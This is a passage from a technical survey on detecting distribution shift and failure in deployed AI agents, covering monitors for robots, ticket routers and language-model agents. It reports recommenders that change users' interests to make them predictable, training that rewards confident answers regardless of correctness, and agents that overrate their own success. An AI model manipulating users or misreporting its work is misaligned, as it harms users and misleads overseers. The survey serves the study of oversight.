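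The drawback of monitoring more features is that many of them, like the legal notice at the end of every ticket, don't matter. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) showed that a monitor can miss an enormous shift for the same reason that the model's predictions remain good.

He simulated pairs of numbers, x and y, where the task was to predict y from x. Each number had a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation was 0.5. The monitor scored each pair by how likely y was given x, so it needed the correct answers as well as the inputs. After 10,000 pairs, he moved the averages from (0, 0) to (2, 2). The monitor's balance grew to more than 10²⁵⁵ times its starting value, and the prediction intervals widened and stopped being reliable. In another run, he moved the averages to (20, 10), a much larger change, and the monitor did not respond.

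With a correlation of 0.5, the best prediction of y rises by 0.5 for every rise of 1 in x. The shift increased x by 20 and y by 10, so the relationship between them was unchanged and the prediction intervals stayed as narrow and reliable as before. The monitor detected the shift when Hallberg Szabadváry combined the score with one that measured how far each pair was from the old average. This would help an operator who wants to know that the population has changed, but it would be a false alarm for one who only wants to protect the predictions.

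In the experiment with the letters, by contrast, failing to detect the shift was harmful. Confidence had the same distribution as before, but a given level of confidence no longer meant the same chance of being right. A feature is safe to ignore only if the right answer doesn't depend on it, and the agent ignoring it is not evidence of that. The router ignores both the legal notice and the subject of the ticket, and the operator needs labels or knowledge of the task to tell which of them determines the right queue.

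Armstrong and colleagues use a small amount of human knowledge in this way. Their method, a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI, collects unlabelled images from 50 levels with moved coins. It then constructs two goals that both fit the original rewards, in this case reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person looks at an example of each and picks the intended one. After further training towards that goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of levels, up from 59.1%. When nobody chose and the agent pursued both goals equally, it collected the coin in 65.4%. The comparison is encouraging, but outsiders can't easily check a proprietary method, and a harder task could have far more than two plausible goals.

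Sometimes the operator can also monitor whatever determines the right answer. When a shop shortens its returns period, for example, its written policy changes even if the customers' requests don't. An operator who records the current policy with each request will easily see when it changes. This doesn't work if nobody has written the rule down, as when customers' tastes change or fraudsters find a new method.

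When the right answers change and nothing else does, the only general way to detect it is to check some of them. When the two support teams exchange duties, the router's accuracy falls from 90% to 10%, so staff would need to check only about five tickets to notice. They would need to check many more to notice a smaller fall.

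## Inputs that depend on time, on the agent's actions and on its learning

Most of the tests described so far assume that inputs are independent of each other, but an agent's inputs seldom are. For example, a robot's position at one moment is close to its position a moment earlier. The agent's actions also affect what it observes next. If it keeps learning, its confidence on the same input can change.

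### When observations repeat each other

Suppose a monitor records an agent's policy entropy at every step, and consecutive values have a correlation of ρ. If the correlation fades by the same factor with each further step, n observations carry about as much information on the mean as

n (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.95, 1,000 observations are worth only about 26. The standard error of their mean is about 6.2 times what the usual formula gives, so a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% raises a false alarm about 75% of the time.

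CUSUM has the same problem. With the earlier settings, k = 0.5 and h = 5, it can raise a false alarm after the daily value rises to 1.5 standard deviations by chance, as it does on about one day in 15. If the values were independent, the next day's would probably be back near zero. With a correlation of 0.95, the value falls slowly, and if it falls at the expected rate, the sum passes 5 on the seventh day without any drift.

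One remedy for the correlation is to keep only every 60th observation, which leaves 16 or 17 nearly independent values out of 1,000. Another is to monitor the difference between each value and its prediction from the previous value. This removes the correlation, but also much of the signal. If entropy rises by one standard deviation and stays there, the differences jump at first, then settle only 0.16 of their own standard deviation above their earlier average.

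If the agent works in separate episodes, the operator can treat each episode as a single observation. The operator runs the monitor on, say, 200 normal episodes, records the highest CUSUM value in each, and sets the alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of those values. Correlation within an episode then doesn't invalidate the threshold, because it affects normal and new episodes alike.

Regular cycles cause false alarms too. If billing makes up 60% of tickets by day and 40% at night, a window of 500 daytime tickets is about 4.5 standard errors away from the overall average of 50%, and the alarm goes off every day. This is not a shift by Wibowo and colleagues' definition, because the rule that produces the cycle has not changed. The operator can compare Monday mornings with past Monday mornings, or use windows of whole weeks. Seasonal cycles are harder to handle, because the reference data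 must span at least a year to cover one.

Uncertainty can also follow a regular pattern within an episode. When Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro applied Monte Carlo dropout to the pendulum task, the agent's uncertainty exceeded the alarm threshold mid-episode in the normal environment, but mainly at the start when gravity was five times its usual strength. A separate threshold for each phase of the episode would probably have distinguished the two environments better.

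### Faults that show only in the order of events

Sometimes the shift consists of errors becoming correlated over time. A smudge on a camera lens produces a run of similar errors, whereas ordinary sensor noise changes from one reading to the next. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that earlier benchmarks neglected such faults. They trained agents on inputs with independent random noise. At a random point in each test episode, they made the noise depend on its value one or two steps earlier, without changing its size.

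A monitor that checks readings one at a time cannot detect this change. If the noise is normally distributed, the KL divergence between single readings before and after the change is zero. For pairs of consecutive readings with a correlation of 0.95, it is 1.16 nats.

The standard detector in the experiment, PEDM, uses an ensemble of models to predict the next state from the current state and action, and treats large errors as signs of a fault. During training, earlier noise did not help to predict later noise, so the best prediction was its average, zero. The same model still predicts zero after the change. On a series of pure noise, its errors are no larger than before because the noise is no larger. Consecutive errors now tend to be similar, but PEDM scores each one separately.

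The researchers' own detector, DEXTER, treats each number in the observation as a series over the last ten steps. It calculates features of each series, such as the number of peaks, the correlation between successive values and the strength of different frequencies. An isolation forest then scores how unusual these features are. It repeatedly splits the data at random values, and unusual cases tend to end up alone after fewer splits. DEXTER needs only normal data for training.

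The table gives the range of AUROCs across noise levels and both kinds of correlation. State noise changes how the environment behaves, while observation noise changes only what the agent receives.

| Where the noise appears | Prediction error (PEDM) | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|
| A series of pure noise | 0.50–0.51 | 0.83–0.89 |
| Observations, Cartpole | 0.51–0.62 | 0.81–0.93 |
| Observations, Acrobot (a two-part pendulum) | 0.50–0.57 | 0.71–0.99 |
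| Observations, Reacher (a robot arm) | 0.50–0.87 | 0.60–0.97 |
| State, Cartpole | 0.56–0.66 | 0.73–0.88 |
| State, Reacher | 0.50–0.55 | 0.51–0.70 |

Nasvytis and colleagues turned the scores into an alarm by adding CUSUM, with the threshold set so that about 1% of normal episodes would trigger it. On the series of pure noise, DEXTER with CUSUM took 20 steps on average to detect one-step correlation and 28 to detect two-step correlation. PEDM with CUSUM averaged 200 steps, the value the researchers assigned when a detector raised no alarm before the episode ended. Accumulating the scores with CUSUM did not help PEDM because its scores contained no signal.

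The researchers also compared DEXTER with PEDM, which uses prediction error, on minor and severe versions of ordinary faults, such as a constant force or a change in body mass. DEXTER had the higher AUROC in nine of ten minor cases, and PEDM in nine of ten severe ones. On Cartpole, PEDM with CUSUM detected severe faults within three steps on average, while DEXTER with CUSUM took 50 or more. Faults that could damage a robot in seconds therefore require a one-step detector such as PEDM, which can run alongside DEXTER.

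A high AUROC did not guarantee a useful alarm. On Reacher, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.98 for a severe constant force, but with CUSUM it raised no alarm before the episodes ended. All the tests were in simulation, and none included noise correlated across sensors.

Later work has improved detectors based on learned dynamics models. In the 2026 comparison by Mittag and colleagues, adding a model of transitions in reverse raised the average AUROC to 0.958, from 0.917 for the best detector based on forward prediction. However, the faults tested included noisy sensors and a stuck actuator, which can alter single transitions, so the improvement may not carry over to faults that show only in the order of events. Detectors could also easily test whether a model's successive prediction errors are correlated, which they should not be if the model is right.

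### Which past to compare with

A monitor can miss slow drift if it compares each week only with the previous one. Suppose account access grows from 20% to 50% of tickets by one percentage point a week. With all other tickets in a single group, the KL divergence of each week from the previous one is about 0.0003 nats at first and 0.0002 nats at the end. The divergence of the last week from the first is 0.22 nats.

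A test with a sliding reference, which compares each week with the one before, almost completely misses this drift. With 1,000 tickets a week, a test at the 5% level has about a 9% chance of raising an alarm in the first week of the drift, compared with 5% when nothing has changed. With a fixed reference of 1,000 tickets from before the drift, the chance of an alarm reaches 89% by the sixth week.

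But a fixed reference goes out of date, as in Solozobov's loan data, where the alarm was eventually on all the time. A sliding reference adapts after each change, so it is better at detecting the next abrupt one. However, data from an undetected failure also enters the reference within a few weeks, and the failure then counts as normal.

ADWIN is a compromise, because it can let slow drift build up in its record before it raises an alarm and discards the older part. An operator who wants to know whether the agent's original tests still apply should also keep the data from those tests as a fixed reference. Even if the alarm has sounded for a month, the operator should replace that reference only after staff have checked the agent's performance on newer data.

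### Shift that the agent causes

A change in the agent's policy can change its inputs even when the environment stays the same. Suppose an agent in a Gridworld can pass an obstacle on the left or the right. The old policy goes left 90% of the time, and after further training it goes left 10% of the time. The KL divergence between the new and old route distributions is 1.76 nats, although each move still has the same effect.

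Wibowo and colleagues discuss a formula from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded data, that separates the two causes. If the starting states have not changed and the agent observes the state directly, the divergence between whole trajectories is

KL(new ‖ old) = average Σ ln [p_new(s′ | s, a) / p_old(s′ | s, a)] + average Σ ln [π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)]

where π is the policy, p gives the probability of the next state, and the averages are over new trajectories. The first sum measures change in the world and the second measures change in the policy. In the obstacle example, the first is zero and the second is 1.76.

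An operator who has kept the old policy can calculate the second sum. Calculating the first usually requires a learned model of the environment, and Wibowo and colleagues warn that an error in such a model does not show that the environment has changed. Such errors are a risk after a policy update, because the agent may visit states for which the old data contain few or no transitions.

An agent's decisions can also change the people or systems that produce its inputs. In *performative prediction*, a model's predictions influence the data on which it later makes predictions. Suppose a shop's agent orders stock to match its sales forecast, and fuller shelves attract more buyers, so that average weekly sales are 30 plus half the forecast. A forecast of 30 leads to sales of 45. If the agent retrains on those sales, it forecasts 45 and the shop sells 52.5. After more rounds, the forecast and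 sales both settle at 60, twice the first forecast, without any outside change.

*Performative Prediction* (2020) calls a model stable when it has the lowest possible error on the data it gives rise to, as the forecast of 60 does. It proves that repeated retraining converges quickly to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the predictions. If each extra unit in the forecast added 1.2 sales instead of 0.5, the forecasts would keep growing with each retraining.

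*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantee to cover any way the data might respond to the model, for learning algorithms that do nearly as well over time as the best fixed model in hindsight. The stable result may be a random mixture of models instead of a single one. Under either result, a stable model may still be a poor one, because a different model might make fewer errors on the data it leads to. A drift monitor with a sliding reference would raise no alarm whether the stable model was good or poor.

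Self-induced shift can look like an improvement. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a news recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks. It can improve by predicting better or by making its users more predictable, for example by driving away those with varied tastes. In the second case, accuracy and confidence may both rise while the user population changes, so monitors of uncertainty and performance would miss the problem, though an input monitor could detect it.

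They tested when a learning algorithm would exploit this possibility. In one test, a model predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the right prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. With ordinary training, which corrects each prediction separately, the model still gave the right answer. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. This can reward learners that made later predictions easier, and it often led to the wrong prediction.

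In a simulated news service, recommenders trained this way changed users' interests earlier, faster and more than ordinarily trained recommenders did. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that they could not benefit from changes they had caused, solved the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation. Some self-induced shift is desirable, as when a collision warning leads to fewer collisions, so detecting a shift is not enough to decide whether to stop it.

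Ordinary drift detectors cannot distinguish changes the agent caused from other changes. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes an experiment to do so. For a spam filter, the method would divide messages into groups by some feature, then block some groups and let others through regardless of what the filter predicts. After a fixed number of messages, it would swap the treatments. If spammers send more of whatever gets through, each group should grow while it is let through and shrink while it is blocked, whereas a change from outside would not be expected to follow the swaps.

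On artificial data, longer trials detected the effect more often. The researchers describe the false detections as few, but the rate reached 20% in some experiments with the statistical test set to 1%. The method became less sensitive as the deployed model handled more of the cases itself. It also requires arbitrary decisions on real cases, which is acceptable for choosing which article to recommend, but rarely for a medical or safety decision.

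### When learning changes the uncertainty

Training tends to lower policy entropy, and in CoinRun it also made entropy worse at identifying new levels. An entropy threshold set at release may therefore slowly stop working if the agent keeps learning.

The ticket router had a confidence threshold of 0.52, which flagged 5% of normal tickets. Suppose that after months of updates, the fifth percentile of confidence on the same tickets has risen to 0.75. A new ticket with a confidence of 0.65 is now very unusual, but the old threshold does not flag it. The operator can correct this by rerunning the updated router on the stored reference tickets and recalculating the threshold.

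Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model on unlabelled inputs as they arrive. A widely used version, TENT, updates the model to lower the entropy of its predictions, because confident predictions are usually more accurate. But a model can also reach zero entropy by giving every input the same label with complete certainty.

Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, give an example with two equally common classes, whose inputs are normally distributed around −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier puts the boundary at zero and is right 84% of the time. Minimising entropy moves the boundary until every input gets the same label, even when the data have not changed. Accuracy falls to 50%, but entropy falls too, so an alarm that responds only to high entropy would not go off.

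On photographs with strong distortions, TENT raised the average accuracy of one network from 51.7% to 62.2% but lowered another's from 31.4% to 25.5%. A fall in entropy after adaptation therefore doesn't show whether the model has recovered.

Bar and colleagues' method, POEM, tries to restore the original distribution of entropy instead of lowering it. Like Hallberg Szabadváry's monitor, it bets imaginary money on ranks, in this case the rank u of each new entropy value among the reference values, from 0 to 1. If nothing has changed, u averages 0.5. The balance starts at 1 and changes with each input:

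new balance = old balance × [1 + ε (u − 0.5)]

POEM uses earlier ranks to set ε between −2 and 2. With ε = 1, a rank of 0.9 multiplies the balance by 1.4 and a rank of 0.2 multiplies it by 0.7. If entropy rises so that every rank is 0.7, the balance passes 20 after 17 inputs. Without a shift, the chance that the balance ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

That guarantee depends on independent inputs. On a correlated stream, recent ranks help to predict the next one, so the monitor can accumulate evidence of a shift when nothing has changed. The monitor also responds only to the average rank, so it can miss changes that cancel out in the average. Bar and colleagues add that a change in how common the classes are could trigger unnecessary adaptation.

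POEM uses the evidence from the bets to adjust the model until its entropy again resembles the reference. In the same test of distorted photographs, it reached 67.4% accuracy with the first network, compared with 64.1% for the best competing method, and 38.9% with the second, compared with 38.6%. On undistorted photographs, POEM changed the model very little, while the competing methods tended to make the model's confidence less accurate.

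Once POEM has matched the entropy, the balance stops growing, whether or not accuracy has recovered. An operator who uses the same signal for adaptation and for the alarm therefore loses much of the alarm's value. Running an unadapted copy of the model alongside would still provide a measure of how far the inputs have moved.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether the adapted model's error rate has risen, using a version of the sequential risk tests that needs no new labels. The monitor flags a case when the model's uncertainty, 1 minus its confidence, exceeds a threshold. After each update, the monitor runs the new model on 1,000 labelled old cases and chooses the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones.

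As in Amoukou and colleagues' test, the share of flagged cases then gives a lower limit on the error rate, provided that any increase in false flags is offset by errors the monitor missed. If this condition holds and the data are independent, the researchers' settings limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 20%.

The monitor raised no alarm on normal photographs or on satellite images where the error rate rose by no more than the tolerated five percentage points. Under strong noise, it raised an alarm in fewer than 25 steps for every adaptation method tested. The assumption held at most time steps for adapted models but failed throughout for an unadapted model under strong noise.

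Schirmer and colleagues also made TENT collapse by setting its learning rate too high. The model soon gave every image the same label, and the monitor detected the failure shortly afterwards. The labelled old cases probably explain how a monitor based on uncertainty could detect the collapse. A collapsed model gets nearly all of those cases wrong too, so the best threshold flags almost everything. An operator could detect such a collapse more directly by measuring accuracy on the old cases after each update, but this would miss errors confined to new kinds of input.

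The monitor failed for methods that adapt only a model's last layer. These methods rescale the layer, which initially makes uncertainty nearly the same for every input, so the monitor could not separate errors from correct answers and missed severe shifts. The distance from an input's embedding to the nearest class was a better signal. The right signal therefore depends on how the model learns as well as on what has changed in the data.

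### Comparing one plan with the next

For a robot that plans several steps ahead, another signal is how much its successive plans differ. Suppose it plans 16 movements, carries out the first eight, and then makes a new plan. The last eight movements of the old plan cover the same period as the first eight of the new one. If these repeatedly differ, the robot may be failing.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into a monitor called STAC. The robots use diffusion policies, which learn from human demonstrations and produce a plan by gradually refining random noise. Because a policy can produce different plans from the same observation, one old plan and one new plan can differ by chance even when the distribution of plans has not changed. STAC therefore samples many plans each time and compares the old and new distributions over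 the period they both cover, using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) or KL divergence.

For example, a policy that goes left around an obstacle in half of its sampled plans and right in the other half has high entropy. If the next set of plans splits the same way, the KL divergence between the two sets is zero. If the share going left falls from 90% to 20% between sets, KL(old ‖ new) is about 1.15 nats. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that, in familiar conditions, the policy's expectations about the world should be accurate and successive plans should agree.

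STAC adds up the distances during an episode and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, typically the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs. Since the threshold applies to whole episodes, correlation between steps does not invalidate it. The threshold guarantees a limit on false alarms only for runs like those used to set it. This guarantee does not cover successful runs in new conditions, nor does it limit how many failures the monitor will miss.

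In one simulation, two mobile robots had to close a box. They succeeded 91% of the time with familiar boxes but only 41% when researchers changed the box's size and shape. The table shows how three kinds of monitor performed on the altered boxes.

| Signal | Failed runs detected | Successful runs with no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from familiar images, using a separate pretrained network | 100% | 0% |
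| Spread of the sampled plans | 28% | 100% |
| Disagreement between successive plans (STAC with MMD) | 99% | 93% |

The image monitor correctly detected that the boxes were new, but it did not distinguish the robots' successes from their failures. STAC did, because the robots' plans became erratic mainly when they failed. STAC detected only 44% of failures in tests designed to make the robot instead stall or confidently put an object in the wrong place. An agent that runs past the coin in CoinRun without hesitating would also look consistent.

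For such cases, Agia and colleagues added a vision-language model, which can answer questions about video, to judge whether the robot was making progress. The combination detected 93% of these failures and raised the false-alarm rate by seven percentage points. On a real robot that pushes a chair, STAC detected eight of ten failures and the combination detected all ten. Each raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. The sample is small, and both monitors detect failures as they happen, which may be too late to prevent damage.

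*EVE* (Ali, Patlin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same disagreement between plans to decide when a robot needs help. When the total disagreement passes a threshold, vision-language models look at the scene and suggest a correction, which the system blends into the robot's next plan. Across seven simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 67.1% to 72.2%. A competing system that checked every step with a specially trained model reached 68.1%. Each check took 11.6 seconds with EVE and one second with the competitor, but EVE made so few checks that its average run was shorter, at 333 seconds against 378.

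The higher success rate depends on the quality of the corrections as well as their timing, so it is only indirect evidence that the alarm works. In plots of six household tasks, failed runs tended to have higher disagreement scores than successful ones, which is more direct evidence. The thresholds ranged from 0.48 to 1.05 depending on the robot and the task, so an operator who moves the monitor to a new robot has to set the threshold again.

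## Whether the signals work for language-model agents

Suppose the company replaces its ticket router with a language-model agent that looks up orders, issues refunds and writes replies. The router chose among three queues, so its entropy measured how evenly its probabilities were spread across them. The new agent writes everything one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, including tool calls such as the name of the refund function followed by an order number and an amount. The model gives every possible next token a probability, so its entropy is as easy to calculate as the router's but much harder to interpret.

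### Wording and meaning

A customer asks an agent how long a refund takes, and the correct answer is five days. The table shows two versions of the agent, each splitting its probability evenly between two replies.

| Possible replies, each with a probability of 0.5 | Entropy over wordings (nats) | Entropy over meanings (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| "Your refund will arrive in five days" or "Expect your refund in five days" | 0.69 | 0 |
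| "Your refund will arrive in five days" or "Your refund will arrive in 30 days" | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Two agents can have the same entropy over wordings even if one is always right and the other is wrong half the time. An instruction to write in a friendlier style could also raise token entropy without affecting accuracy.

Wording matters less in tool calls because the required format leaves little choice for most tokens. *ATLAS-RTC* (Cruz, 2026) uses token entropy, the largest token probability and the total probability of invalid tokens to detect malformed calls while a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, is still writing them. The system's corrections raised the share of calls that were valid at the first attempt from 28% to 58%. The signals do not capture changes in meaning, as Cruz notes, so a well-formed refund call with the wrong amount could go undetected.

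Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, addressed the problem of wording by calculating entropy over meanings. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times. They used ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which another language model can judge.
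3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, or use each group's share of the answers if the probabilities are unavailable.
4. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

If seven of ten differently worded replies mean five days and three mean 30 days, semantic entropy is 0.61 nats. Counting each wording separately would give 2.30 nats, the same as for ten differently worded replies that all meant five days.

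Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. A classifier trained on the model's embeddings to predict errors scored 0.687 and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy needs no such training, which is an advantage when the inputs shift.

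Semantic entropy detects answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. It misses mistakes that the model makes every time, so an agent that always quotes last year's returns policy has a semantic entropy of zero. The method can also group answers too strictly. In one example, it separated answers that gave a full date from answers that gave only the year, and wrongly flagged the model as unsure.

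Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as sampling one, and there can be up to 45 pairs to compare. For an agent, each sample may be a whole task, and an operator can't repeat a task that issues a real refund, except in a simulation. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran agents eight times on each of several hundred research questions and compared the final answers. Averaged over two models and three benchmarks, semantic entropy based on counting answers had an AUROC of 0.82. The version that used token probabilities scored only 0.67, perhaps because these still depend on wording and length. Asking the agent for its confidence at the end of one run scored 0.84, with about an eighth of the compute.

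Researchers are still refining measures of semantic uncertainty. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a recent paper, gives the common explanation that models produce arbitrary answers because training rewards fluent answers instead of admissions of ignorance.

### How training changes confidence

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Its developers then post-train it with example answers and reinforcement learning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that models are usually well calibrated over meanings before post-training. If 70% of a model's sampled answers to a question have the same meaning, that answer is right about 70% of the time. This held even for models with under a billion parameters. Post-training or step-by-step reasoning before answering could break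 this calibration.

One cause of this overconfidence is the reward used in training. Developers who train a model on human preferences often use a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models tend to favor confident answers, whether or not the answers are right.

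Automatic marking creates a similar incentive. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. There is also no penalty for claiming to be 99% sure. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) therefore adds a reward for calibration. One way is to subtract the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome. For the same guess, the average penalty would be 0.78 points for stating 99% confidence and 0.16 for stating 20%. The method cut calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one page.

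Reinforcement learning can also concentrate probability on fewer tokens. In *CARE-RFT* (2026), a small Qwen model's token entropy collapsed during training with GRPO, a common algorithm, leaving a calibration error of 0.210. A version of the training that limited how far the model could move from its starting point kept more entropy and had an error of 0.132. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that after GRPO training, Llama-3.1-8B still gave right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones on average, but the gap had narrowed.

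Reinforcement learning does not have to make a model overconfident. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trained a model to report an uncertainty based on entropy. Calibration error fell from 42% to 7.2% on general-knowledge questions and from 32% to 3.2% on mathematics problems that were not in the training data. However, the AUROC on the mathematics problems rose only from 0.54 to 0.67, so the reported uncertainty still did not separate right answers from wrong ones very well.

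An operator may therefore see entropy fall sharply when the provider releases a new model version, even if customers write exactly the same tickets. The old reference distribution then no longer applies.

### When the provider withholds probabilities

Many providers do not give access to token probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares the alternatives. A model's stated confidence takes almost no extra computation to obtain but has little theoretical basis. Agreement between samples has a better basis but often takes too much computation for long tasks.

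They tested three signals on τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer and can change records in a database. The table gives the AUROC for telling successful conversations from failed ones, using each signal's average over the whole conversation.

| Model and type of service | Success rate | Token probability | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
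| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

None of these results would support a useful alarm for single conversations, and no signal is consistently the best. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) reports even worse results for τ² tasks. Stated confidence scored 0.485 for airline service and 0.523 for retail, while the probability of the agent's text scored 0.205 and 0.301. The text-probability scores are far below 0.5, which means that this signal ranked conversations in the wrong order. Length may be part of the reason. The total probability of a text falls with every token, so an agent that gives up early and writes less can produce a more probable text.

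Operators can log an agent's actions no matter what the model provider withholds. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with a count of the steps taken. They used ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent has up to 50 steps to complete a chore. With Qwen3.5-9B, the step count predicted success with an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.533 for stated confidence, because successful runs tended to finish early while failing ones continued towards the limit. With Llama-3.1-8B, stated confidence scored 0.293, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so an operator would have done better to ignore it.

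The step count does not work well on every task. When Lin and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro questions from HotpotQA, most runs took about three steps and the count scored 0.495. Stated confidence ranked those runs better. An operator should therefore compare any confidence signal with the step count on the agent's own tasks before adopting a more elaborate method.

### Whether doubt at one step predicts failure

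A reliable warning halfway through a task could save the cost of the remaining steps. Li and colleagues looked for such a warning in five models, which had between 27 billion and one trillion parameters. The agents searched the web to answer questions from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart and Humanity's Last Exam, and stated their confidence at every step.

At the last step, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any signal based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 when 90% of the way through. Classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

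The researchers think the agents' frequent changes of direction explain much of this. In BrowseComp, agents explicitly changed approach at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. Low confidence in a search that the agent is about to abandon is weak evidence about the final answer. After the last change, the correlation between confidence and correctness rose from below 0.15 to between 0.3 and 0.5.

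Early confidence was more informative in Terminal-Bench, where agents work on a computer through typed commands. Halfway through a task, the AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. These agents changed direction less often, perhaps because commands alter files and an early mistake can affect everything that follows. A customer-service agent that changes accounts may be more like these agents than like those that only search.

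On the search tasks, an alarm that flagged runs with confidence below 80% was more precise at the end of a run than halfway through. Of the runs flagged at the halfway point, 68% went on to fail, compared with 62% of all runs. Of those flagged at the end, 95% had failed, although the alarm caught only 46% of the failures. Restarting after a doubtful answer also produced more correct answers than pausing to reflect during a run, for about the same number of steps, but restarting can't undo actions such as issuing a refund. A live monitor also can't identify the halfway point, because a run's length is known only after it ends.

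In the ALFWorld experiment's runs that contained an error, the average stated confidence in the action at the first error was 0.86 for Qwen and 0.84 for Llama. At most about a third of those actions can therefore have had confidence below 0.5, so an alarm set at that level would have missed most first errors. Only 10% of these runs succeeded with Qwen and 8% with Llama.

A monitor that multiplies the success rates of individual steps can underestimate the chance of completing a task, because it assumes that the steps are independent. Over 50 steps, the product of Qwen's step success rates was 14%, but 27% of runs had no wrong step because the errors were concentrated in certain runs.

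### Whether agents overrate their success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked each model to predict whether an agent built on it would solve each of 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The predictor examined the code before, during and after the agent's work. Newer models have since replaced all three in the table, but the gap is still striking.

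| Model | Tasks solved | Average prediction after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code did not help the models tell successes from failures. AUROC was slightly lower afterwards for all three, but the differences are too small to be conclusive with 100 tasks. The researchers suggest that seeing a plausible solution makes the reviewer less attentive to the task's difficulty.

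Predictions of success made during the work could also be misleading. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three quarters of the way through. It fell in both successful and failed runs, so an alarm with one fixed threshold would have gone off in the later part of most runs. In Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, by contrast, Qwen's predictions were 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten, partly because runs that last that long usually fail.

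A more capable model can be worse calibrated. On the same 300 HotpotQA questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72% correctly and the older Qwen2.5-32B answered 66%, but Gemini's calibration error was about twice as high (0.248 versus 0.125). A drift alarm can still work when the bias in confidence is constant, because the operator compares confidence with its past values. In these experiments, however, the bias changed with the model and the stage of the task, which makes it harder to correct.

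### Monitoring queries at scale

Input monitoring doesn't rely on the agent's own confidence estimates, but privacy often prevents companies from reading their customers' messages. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxyDrift, a system that works without access to the text. Microsoft runs it in a set of office applications with hundreds of millions of users.

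Inside the protected environment, a language model describes each query in 17 categories, such as the user's intent, the subject and the tone. The system measures another four directly, including language and length. Only these 21 labels leave the environment. ProxyDrift then compares their distribution in live traffic with their distribution in the company's test set, using the square root of a rescaled Jensen-Shannon divergence. To put the distance d on a common scale, it shuffles the test set's shares among the categories many times and calculates

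alignment = 1 − d / (average distance after shuffling)

with a minimum of zero. The overall score is a weighted average over the 21 descriptions. It gives more weight to those that experts consider important and less to those that mostly repeat information from others.

For example, suppose three ticket topics make up 50%, 30% and 20% of live traffic and 40%, 30% and 30% of the test set. The distance is 0.106, the average after shuffling is 0.163, and the alignment is 0.35. ProxyDrift labels any alignment below one third as bad, so this one is barely acceptable, even though the PSI of 0.063 is below the usual threshold for concern. The alignment is low partly because the live shares are fairly even, so shuffling does not move the test set very far from them.

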